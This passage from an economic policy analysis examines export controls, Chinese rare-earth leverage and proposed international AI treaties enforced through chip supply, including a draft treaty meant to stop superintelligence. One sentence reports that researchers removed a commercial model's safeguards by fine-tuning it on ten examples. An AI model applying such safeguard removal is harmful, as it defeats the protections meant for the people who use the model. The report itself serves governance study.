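China's leverage over rare earths had already caused alarm in September 2010, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and Japanese importers then reported that Chinese rare earth shipments had stopped, though China denied imposing an embargo. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but China had also suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, so rare earths were not the only pressure. China had cut its rare earth export quotas for all countries that summer, which makes it difficult to say how much of the shortage was aimed at Japan.

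Prices soared and then collapsed as buyers used less and new supply appeared. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2012 and won in 2014, and China abolished them the next year. By then low prices were ruining China's new competitors. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, filed for bankruptcy in 2015.

Japan kept working to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. It lent money to Lynas, an Australian company that refines them in Malaysia, and paid its own manufacturers to find ways of using less. Japan's total demand is now 30 per cent lower than in 2010, according to the IEA, and Malaysia has become the second-largest refiner, though far behind China. Yet after Japan's fifteen years of preparation, Baskaran and Martin still count it among the two countries hit hardest by China's current controls. China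 had also tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026.

### Building a replacement

Governments have tried to prevent another failure like Molycorp's by protecting new producers from low prices. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to take a stake of about 15 per cent in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. MP plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028, which would raise its capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year, compared with the 58,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2024.

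The main obstacle to meeting the demand for magnet rare earths outside China is a shortage of refining and magnet-making capacity, not money. The IEA estimates that meeting this demand would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, and governments committed $65 billion to critical minerals of all kinds in 2025 alone. But most of the new projects are mines. By 2035, existing and announced projects outside China would mine over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, refine less than 40,000 and turn about 18,000 into metals, alloys and magnets.

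These magnets are roughly 30 per cent rare earth by weight, so 18,000 tonnes of rare earth would make at most about 60,000 tonnes of magnets. That is close to what China exported in 2024, but the IEA expects demand outside China to grow by half by 2035. The agency projects that China will then still do 70 per cent of the refining if the planned projects open on time.

Stockpiles could help sooner. The IEA estimates the net operating cost of storing a year's worth of vulnerable imports for every country outside China at about $200 million. A stockpile would not replace Chinese supply, but it would give carmakers the time they lacked in 2025 to wait out licensing delays.

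Replacing Chinese minerals is going slowly, as the American military's experience shows. In July 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to grant exceptions for Chinese minerals only in rare cases from 1 January 2027. Contractors warned that without exceptions they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines needed for the war with Iran. Interfax's *США оставят исключения в запрете минерального сырья из Китая* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Pentagon had told suppliers it would allow exceptions where necessary.

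### When the target can retaliate

If a target controls an input of its own, the coalition has to count the cost of retaliation as well as its lost sales. Suppose a new chip restriction is worth $10 billion a year to the United States in security and costs its companies $4 billion in sales. The restriction is worth imposing unless China would respond by holding back magnets, at a cost of $8 billion to American factories, which would bring the total cost to $12 billion.

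The actual cost of the controls is very uncertain. The IEA estimates that the October controls, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. This figure is the total value of the goods that depend on the materials. It is not a forecast of losses, because China would grant some licences and manufacturers would redesign some products. But retaliation would cost China much less than it would cost its targets, because rare earths are a tiny part of China's exports.

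China could also act quickly because it had no allies to persuade. The United States took months to reach an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking tools, and they are still arguing about the details. China's commerce ministry answered the Affiliates Rule in ten days. But because China acts alone, it has no partners to share the blame. It imposed the April licence requirements in response to American tariffs, but they shut European factories and gave governments a reason to cooperate on minerals, partly through Pax Silica. The United States has signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals under Trump's second administration, though most are not legally binding.

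Those governments remain exposed to different degrees, and China can treat each one differently. The EU gets 98 per cent of its rare earth magnets from China, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). If the MATCH Act made the Netherlands stop selling machines to China, Chinese officials could delay licences for European carmakers while approving American ones. Europe would then suffer for a policy made in Washington, and the Dutch would have another reason to resist it. Based on the IEA's projections, China will probably still have that option when the act's five years run out.

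## Proposals for an AI agreement enforced through chips

The American chip controls determine who may build powerful AI, but they set almost no safety requirements for building it. Several researchers have proposed selling chips only to countries that accept common safety rules. Their proposals differ on whether the coalition should include China, and no government has adopted any of them.

Three of the designs are detailed enough to compare. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty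 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders think that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building such a system until the main dangers have solutions.

| | Certification of countries | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Any certified country, perhaps starting with a small group | Any country with certified rules for the largest AI models | The United States and China, then as many others as will join |
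| What outsiders lose | Chips, and markets for products containing their AI | Advanced chips | AI chips and the machines to make them |
| Price of admission | Laws that meet international standards, and the capacity to enforce them | Oversight of the largest training runs | An end to large training runs and some research, with chips under inspection |
| Who checks | An international body audits governments, which supervise companies | An international agency monitors companies and data centres | A technical body, with inspectors from the United States and China |

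### Certifying whole countries

The organisation that Trager and colleagues describe would assess each country's laws and regulators, and those regulators would oversee the companies. Aviation already works this way. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's government falls short of international safety standards. Keeping foreign inspectors out of AI companies would also make it harder for rival states to steal the companies' secrets.

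Certified countries would refuse to import products that embody AI from uncertified countries or to sell them chips. They could also make enforcing these bans a condition of certification. If Canada kept buying cheap AI services from an uncertified country, for example, it would risk losing its own certification, and with it access to other certified countries' chips and customers. Enforcing a rule usually requires countries to coordinate, but here each country would have its own reason to enforce the bans unless enough others agreed to stop.

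The import ban would be hard to apply to software, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. A Brazilian accounting program might run on a Chinese model whose weights the developers downloaded for free. If China were uncertified, every importer would need to know that the program used a Chinese model. Since Chinese models make up about two-fifths of downloads from the main site for sharing models, the ban could apply to products from many certified countries.

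The proposal covers general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety, and leaves the standards to later negotiation. It sets no limit on computing power. It excludes military AI, on the grounds that arms control will take longer.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield would start close supervision at 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much, and raise the threshold over time so that supervision covers only a few of the largest systems.

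A government would have to require companies to report such training runs in advance, protect the models from theft and let independent experts test them. An International AI Agency would check that the government did this, perhaps eventually by inspecting data centres. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The agency would also help members use AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear power.

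The chip agreement would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number. Auditors would then follow chips from owner to owner and check random samples. Access to chips would depend on the agency's approval only at the last stage.

China's position in this design is unsettled. It could in principle earn certification, and it has taken part in the AI summits from which Belfield expects the agency to grow. But the agreement would build on American export controls that deny China the best chips, so Washington would have to lift them if China were certified. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to pool their largest training runs in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's final phase.

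### A treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which Belfield's supervision begins, and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs above 10²² need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would prohibit repeating that run.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which adds up to 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A company that secretly misused a cluster of that size would therefore make slow progress.

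Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. The rule for chipmaking machines would be stricter, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Even a sale between members would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Taken literally, that would let China block ASML from selling a machine to Intel. Outsiders would also need permission to buy ordinary chips made at 28 nanometres or finer, including many used in cars, so refusal could do damage well beyond a country's AI industry. Outsiders could still rent inspected AI chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw that access too.

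If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. This goes well beyond setting conditions on the supply of chips. The treaty can't bind a country that has not joined, so the draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, although that article refers to an armed attack. Members would promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but the country attacked would not have agreed to this. A country that joined to avoid an unlawful strike could also argue that its consent was void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention.

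### What the AI companies asked of the G7

The heads of three leading AI companies made simpler requests to G7 leaders at a lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation on access to the most advanced models and a trade in chips and components that excludes China, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community". Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially.

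Only Amodei's request explicitly excluded China. Hassabis's body would presumably start without it, though he does not say in Axios' *New global order* (2026) whether it could join later. OpenAI had been more open to Chinese membership. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that a month earlier OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had backed a US-led body that included China and resembled the International Atomic Energy Agency. But all three men urged Western powers to keep democracies ahead in AI, according to Axios, so OpenAI may have wanted China in a safety forum without wanting it to catch up.

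The requests also differed in what an outsider would lose. Amodei's chip trade would deny China hardware. The forum Altman described at the lunch had no penalty for staying out, but he added one two weeks later in an article for the Financial Times. The forum would make AI technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Outsiders would apparently lose access to AI models more than to chips.

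Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that common standards would spare the companies many conflicting national rules. It recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and ignoring the standards carries a penalty. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that fall short of the task force's standards, including non-members, risk a blacklisting that damages their access to finance.

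### Why chips look like good leverage

Chips have fewer makers than nuclear equipment does. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory used with them.

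Large clusters of chips are also easy to find, because they need big buildings and a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate almost any data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably most with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their own limit of 16 is far below that, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

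Finding the chips does not show what they are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict them. In tests, software has recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody was trying to disguise the training. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be more reliable. Chip companies would need five and a half to eight years to introduce one, including four years after development to put it into enough machines. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then. Until such meters exist, a strict treaty needs inspectors inside data centres.

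A chip coalition can also reward members that follow the rules by continuing to supply them with each new generation of chips. In MIRI's draft, members could also keep running the AI models they already had.

### Training gets cheaper every year

Better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power even if nobody breaks it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the most the draft allows, would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

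Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from such gains that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models at low cost despite the controls. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about two thousand Nvidia chips, so it showed only how to manage with fewer good chips. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

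How much the objection matters depends on the coalition's aim. Suppose the coalition has ten times as many chips as a rival. If training comes to need only a third as much computation for both, the coalition can still train with ten times as much computation as the rival, so it keeps its advantage. But that advantage doesn't help if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a particular level of danger, because each year more countries and companies can reach that level with the chips they already have.

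MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well, with a draft agreement that would ban work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of their jobs. They also admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might find a new approach. A treaty that relies on chips because they are easy to count would therefore also have to police ideas, which are hard to monitor. Belfield's proposal has no comparable research ban, and he concedes that large algorithmic improvements would greatly weaken the case for it.

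Lower limits would not catch every danger either, because some dangerous training uses too little computing power for any limit to prevent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke a commercial model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Chatham House recommends layered controls that limit training, restrict who can run powerful models and at what scale, and check cloud customers. Scher and colleagues also expect that controls would have to cover running models once AI can do much of AI research. AI systems already do part of that research at the leading companies, so a treaty negotiated now would probably need controls on running models from the start.

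### Rival factories and broken promises

Excluding a country gives it a reason to build its own chips. This is a serious objection to a design that shuts China out altogether, as Amodei's chip trade would, although China was already paying for substitutes before the 2022 controls. The objection is weaker against a design that lets countries join. Most countries could not afford a chip industry and would not need one if the rules were tolerable, just as most never built plants to enrich uranium. MIRI's draft would limit China's own chip production directly by monitoring its factories, but China would have to agree to that first.

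Other governments also have to believe they will get the chips if they obey. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", citing the reversals over the Diffusion Rule and Nvidia's H200. It advises American allies to spread their AI infrastructure among like-minded countries, so that no single government controls all of it.

The earlier comparison can include this doubt. A country obeyed if C, the cost of the rule, was less than V − S, the gain from access over its best substitute. Now suppose there is a chance r that Washington cuts it off anyway. It obeys only if

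C < (1 − r)(V − S)

If access is worth $10 billion, a substitute is worth $4 billion and the rule costs $3 billion, a non-member no longer gains by obeying once r, the chance of getting access despite disobeying, reaches one half. If the rule costs $5 billion, that threshold falls to one sixth.

The G7 leaders had seen such a cut-off days before the Évian lunch, when the United States put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) describes the result as a temporary ban on access by foreigners. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that American companies would suffer if their government could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to ICTbusiness' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. The government that imposed these controls on models also decides who gets the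 chips.

Writing the terms into a treaty would make them somewhat more believable, though a later president could withdraw. MIRI's draft might make them less believable, because its technical body must authorise every chip sale and either the United States or China can veto that body's decisions. A third country could obey every rule and still lose its supply because one of the two objected. Sharing control among several chip suppliers would do more to make the terms believable if no single supplier could cut off a country that obeyed.

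### Rules written by those who have the chips

The countries that already have the chips would write most of the rules. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the processors AI needs. For most other countries, free open-weight models are one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company.

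Gomes argues that restricting access without offering an alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips and computers that nobody monitors. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes would instead let model weights circulate widely and build monitoring into the chips that run them, with a multilateral body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee it. Countries could keep using free models, so they would give up less by complying. However, the plan depends partly on tamper-resistant chip technology that is still years away.

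The three designs would give outsiders very different amounts of influence once they joined. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes members of civil society and countries without leading AI companies, though they accept that powerful states may demand permanent seats or weighted votes as a condition of taking part. MIRI's draft lets other members suggest amendments, but the Executive Council can ignore them and adopt its own, so a country that joined would be accepting in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed.

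A defender of MIRI's draft could reply that superintelligence endangers everyone, and that the treaty would stop the two leaders as well, whereas the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons. The leaders would still keep an advantage, because by mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the proposed limit. The owners could keep using these models, while a newcomer could not train a comparable one.

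Rules can gain support after they are introduced, as the nuclear suppliers' inspection condition did, but in that case most countries already wanted their neighbours inspected. Governments do not yet agree that superintelligence is a danger comparable to nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

### With China inside or outside

A coalition aimed at China has to keep the suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines cooperating and stop other countries from passing chips on to China. It can slow China down, but it can't halt AI development, because a halt would bind only its own members. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The coalition's safety rules can therefore delay its members only by as much time as their lead allows.

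If the United States and China both joined the agreement and brought in Taiwan and the other main suppliers, an outsider would have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips, so its substitute, S, would be close to zero. The main problem would then be cheating by the two leading members. Neither could discipline the other simply by withholding hardware, since China makes some chips of its own and could hold back rare earths in return.

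The United States and China would each need to detect a secret project in the other's territory. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. The draft relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services and on offering asylum to whistleblowers.

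The two countries would also lack full go-it-alone power. Scher and colleagues expect that if only those two stopped, the next competitor would catch up within a couple of years. An outsider able to build advanced AI without the two countries' chips could therefore demand major concessions for joining. Few countries could gain that ability soon, but the draft includes a threat of force partly to address the possibility.

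The two kinds of coalition also need opposite policies on chip sales to China. MIRI's draft presumes that members may buy chips from one another, so it would end most American controls on China. Washington could offer to lift those controls in return for Chinese limits on AI, but the offer loses value as Chinese chip factories improve.

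## How a hardware chokepoint differs from market access

Measured by compliance, leverage, cost and duration, the cases have very uneven records:

| Case | Did outsiders obey, or the target go without? | Would they have done so anyway? | What did it cost the coalition? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA | Mexico joined | Evidence too weak | Evidence too weak | 26 years, then a successor |
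| European Monetary System | Italy joined; Britain waited 11 years | Italy perhaps | A looser limit for the lira | Both left the mechanism in 1992 |
| Uruguay Round | Nearly all joined | India probably not | Less power to choose negotiating partners | Patent rules still in force |
| Ozone treaty | Every UN member joined | Partly, as substitutes appeared | Over $2 billion in aid by 2007 | Since 1989 |
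| European carbon charge | India is building a carbon market | China had its own plans | Trade disputes | Too early to tell |
| Nuclear suppliers | Most did; India and Pakistan did not | Mostly, under the NPT | Evidence too weak | Since 1978, with an exemption for India |
| Symphonie launches | France and West Germany obeyed | France probably not | A stronger case for Ariane | The satellites' ten years |
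| Dollar sanctions on Iran | European firms left; Iran did not yield | The firms would have stayed | Allied resentment | Oil exports partly recovered by 2024 |
| Russian oil price cap | Only in part | India gained from it | Tanker business lost to the shadow fleet | Weakened within two years |
| Chipmaking machines | China has no EUV machines from ASML | ASML had a Chinese order | Lost sales in China | EUV ban since 2019 |
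| AI chips in third countries | G42 did; Malaysia has promised to | G42 probably not | Lost sales, resentment in Singapore | Too early to tell |
| Chinese rare earths | Washington suspended one rule | Probably not | Buyers are funding rivals | Truce runs to January 2027 |

Nobody has established whether Mexico would have preferred a world without the US–Canada agreement, or what the United States and Canada gave up to admit Mexico to NAFTA. The nuclear suppliers' losses are unclear because nobody records the reactors that buyers decided not to order.

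Outsiders have complied longest where the coalition controlled a market. The main exception is the nuclear rules, where compliance lasted mostly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These results alone don't show which kind of leverage is stronger, because the market coalitions wanted outsiders to join, while several of the hardware coalitions had the harder aim of keeping a target out.

### Who pays when a coalition withholds

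A tariff raises revenue for the government that imposes it, while blocking chip sales raises none. In Nordhaus's climate club model, most of what the United States gained by joining came from tariffs on the remaining non-members. The losses also fall on different groups. Tariffs raise prices for consumers, who are numerous and poorly organised, whereas blocked chip sales hurt a few companies that know how much they have lost.

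After Washington blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, the company's sales of it fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Companies that lose sales this way lobby hard, and IGCC, a University of California research institute, attributes the end of the AI Diffusion Rule to industry lobbying. The Trump administration has tried to raise revenue from hardware controls, as a tariff would, by selling H200 licences for a quarter of the proceeds, but this raises money only if the chips are sold.

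Withholding a product costs the supplier less when the product is scarce, as ASML's machines are, because other customers can buy some of the withheld units. Closing a market, by contrast, costs least when goods are plentiful, because importers can easily buy them elsewhere.

### Substitutes for markets and for machines

An exporter cannot create another market like the European Union. It can sell to other customers immediately, but they will seldom buy as much or pay as well. Its position then changes slowly, as other economies grow.

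Replacing hardware takes longer to start but can end the leverage altogether. Russia assembled its tanker fleet in about two years because old tankers were for sale. Ariane flew six years after its approval. Twelve years after its contract with West Germany, Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium. Japan has tried for fifteen years to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths but still relies on them, because the skills needed to refine them were not for sale.

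With AI chips, outsiders have to replace a product that keeps improving. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100 chips, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Much of Huawei's memory came from foreign stockpiles or smugglers. With only Chinese memory, its share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028.

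Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, but Epoch AI still expects Nvidia's lead to widen. In terms of the earlier comparison, S rises as the substitute improves, but V rises faster, so V − S grows.

That measure overstates the gap for some buyers. At the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT moves as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300. For running finished models, this can matter more than raw speed. A country that only wants to run models may find Huawei's chips good enough long before a company training the largest models does, if Huawei has any to spare.

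### Taking back what outsiders already have

The United States can raise a tariff on Malaysian furniture one month and lower it the next, if its treaties and courts allow, but it can't take back a chip that has already been sold. When Reagan banned equipment for the Soviet pipeline, General Electric had already delivered about twenty sets of turbine rotors. Chinese factories today own at least 340 of the DUV machines that Congress wants to ban.

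After a coalition sells hardware, it controls only what the buyer will need next: fuel, parts, repairs and newer models. The United States kept leverage over Tarapur because the reactors needed new fuel.

American officials have been cautious about chips already in use. In May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies, BIS told "bona fide" data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Holland & Knight points out that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator.

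The November rule on rented computing power goes further, but its legal basis is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A data centre operator in Johor could argue that Congress would not have needed the bill if BIS already had the power.

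### Where a breach happens

Goods entering a restricted market must pass through the coalition's own customs, but chips sold to a third country can be resold far from the coalition's borders. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a median of 452,000 and a similarly wide range.

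Trade statistics provide independent evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit.

Customs officers can't always tell how imports were made, either. They could not have identified circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and Europe's carbon charge has to rely on foreign factories' emissions records.

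Some hardware is easy to track. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, ASML has sold relatively few of them, and its engineers maintain them. Anyone with a radio receiver could have detected commercial traffic on the Symphonie satellite. AI chips are harder to track because there are millions of them and each fits in a suitcase.

Repairs also give the supplier information about its products. An engineer who visits a Chinese factory learns which machines the factory has and whether they are running. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service smuggled clusters, so the chips that most concern Washington are also the ones Nvidia is least likely to see. A complete servicing ban would likewise prevent ASML from seeing its machines in the factories the ban covers.

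### When one defection is enough

Suppose four countries each buy a tenth of an exporter's output and threaten to stop. If one drops out, the exporter would lose 30 per cent of its sales instead of 40, so the threat is weaker but still serious. The United States and the European Community had such large markets that the two of them were enough to threaten the GATT's other members. In Barrett's ozone example, by contrast, eight of eleven countries had to join before joining was worthwhile.

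Suppose four countries make the same machine and refuse to sell it. If one of them starts selling and has enough capacity, the buyer gets all the machines it wants, so every producer has to keep refusing. France could have undermined the nuclear suppliers this way, and Tokyo Electron could do the same to Applied Materials.

When suppliers' products work only together, as in chipmaking, completely blocking any one step is enough to stop a factory. The ban on EUV machines has held partly because the Dutch government could enforce it alone, while a ban on immersion machines also needs Japan's cooperation.

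The United States could likewise act alone over dollar payments and Symphonie, and China over rare earths, because each controlled an indispensable input by itself. A coalition drafting a chip agreement would therefore do better to choose the production step with the fewest makers than to recruit as many governments as possible. It would still need the cooperation of countries such as Malaysia to prevent diversion.

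### A flow of sales and a stock of chips

An exporter that sells $100 million of goods a year to a market loses that income as soon as the market closes, and recovers it only as it finds other buyers. A country cut off from AI chips keeps the ones it already owns, so it falls behind gradually, as those chips wear out and others buy newer ones.

How quickly this happens depends mainly on how fast everyone else's computing power is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a country and its rival each have 100 units of computing power, and both totals have been growing at that rate. The country then loses its supply of chips and makes none of its own.

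Suppose also that a chip lasts four years, close to the median of 3.9 years that Epoch AI found between a modern chip's release and its last use in training one of the ten largest models of the time. Because the country's purchases had been growing so fast, about 62 of its 100 units are less than a year old and only 4 are in their final year.

A year after the cutoff, 96 of the units still work, but the rival has 250, so the country has 38 per cent of the rival's computing power. After two years it has 86 units against 625, or 14 per cent. After four years its last chips have worn out.

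Two changes to the example show the effects of repairs and renting. In the first, nobody will repair the chips, and 9 per cent of them fail each year, a rate Tom's Hardware derived from Meta's records of training a model on 16,384 H100s. In the second, the country rents 37 per cent of its computing power from data centres abroad. That is roughly China's position, according to ChinaTalk, which estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to them, though the true number rented could be 600,000 or 1.8 million.

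The table gives the country's computing power as a percentage of its rival's:

| Time since the cutoff | Owns all its chips | Owns them but gets no repairs | Rents 37% and can keep renting | Rents 37% and loses that too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first day | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| 1 year | 38 | 35 | 61 | 24 |
| 2 years | 14 | 11 | 46 | 9 |
| 4 years | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0 |

A servicing ban would add little to an embargo on chips, because most of the harm comes from the rival's growth. It would add a great deal to an embargo on chipmaking machines, which last for decades but whose yields soon fall without ASML's maintenance.

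Renting has a much larger effect. If the rented part can grow as fast as the rival's own chips, the embargo has no further effect once the country has fallen to 37 per cent. But rented computing power is a flow, like an exporter's sales, and a coalition that controls the data centres can stop it in a day. By allowing rentals, the coalition denies the rival less computing power but gains something it can threaten to take away. The November rule leaves the coalition with much less to threaten China with.

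Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a chip's useful life at one to three years, because of heat, electrical stress and the arrival of better chips. Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts this and cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server built on the A100, a chip from 2020. The disagreement hardly matters for the country's relative position, because even if its chips lasted for ever, it would have less than 3 per cent of its rival's computing power after four years.

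The growth rate matters far more. If the rival grew by only 20 per cent a year and the country's chips never wore out, the country would still have 48 per cent after four years. A chip coalition's leverage therefore depends on its members continuing to make rapid progress, which is a problem for a coalition that wants to slow AI down.

The example understates China's computing power, since Huawei and others would keep producing chips. It also compares China only with its rival. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, China's 86 remaining units could do after two years what would have taken about 780 at the start. China would be far behind its rival but could still train more capable models than it could before the cutoff.

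### How often sanctions work

A country can lose most of its relative computing power without changing its policy. Research estimates of how often economic sanctions change policy vary enormously with the definition of success.

In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. A later edition with 204 cases put the success rate at 34 per cent. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five, which would make the rate about 4 per cent. He attributed 18 of the others to military force and found no real concession in eight. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions, and three were impossible to judge.

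Elliott replied that governments seldom use sanctions alone, so it is unreasonable to demand that sanctions work without force. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for the think tank Chatham House, similarly advise using sanctions alongside diplomacy, and recommend that governments develop a common measure of how well they work. Pape's exclusion of trade disputes also matters, because a country that changes its patent law to keep access to the American market has done what a rule-making coalition wants.

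Both counts cover mainly sanctions that governments imposed, which creates a selection effect. An outsider that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions start, so the cases in the data are often the most stubborn ones. For example, members of the ozone treaty never had to carry out its threatened ban on products. Drezner argued in a 2003 article that many attempts at economic coercion end at the threat stage, and that these produce larger concessions than imposed sanctions do.

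The published success rates for threats and sanctions are a poor guide to what a new chip agreement could achieve. Suppose a coalition threatens 100 outsiders. Sixty comply at once, and ten of the other 40 give in after the coalition sanctions them. The success rate is 25 per cent for the sanctions and 70 per cent for the threats and sanctions together. But if 30 of the 60 would have adopted the rule anyway, the coalition changed the behaviour of only 40 outsiders, so neither rate is right. Coalitions also avoid making threats they expect to fail, which raises the apparent success rate further.

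Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, names three conditions for sanctions to succeed: the sanctioning countries must be able to impose costs while bearing their own, the target must have few alternatives, and the promise to lift the sanctions if the target complies must be credible. Iacoviello also finds that gradual escalation gives targets time to adapt. Chinese factories used such time in 2023 to stock up on ASML's machines before the Dutch controls took effect.

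### Denial needs a threat and obedience needs a promise

Many discussions of chip controls concentrate on the threat. The earlier comparisons took an outsider's doubts about the threat and about the promise one at a time, but it can have both at once. Let q be its estimate of the chance that it will receive the input if it obeys, and d the chance that it will get the input even if it refuses. It complies if

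C < (q − d)(V − S)

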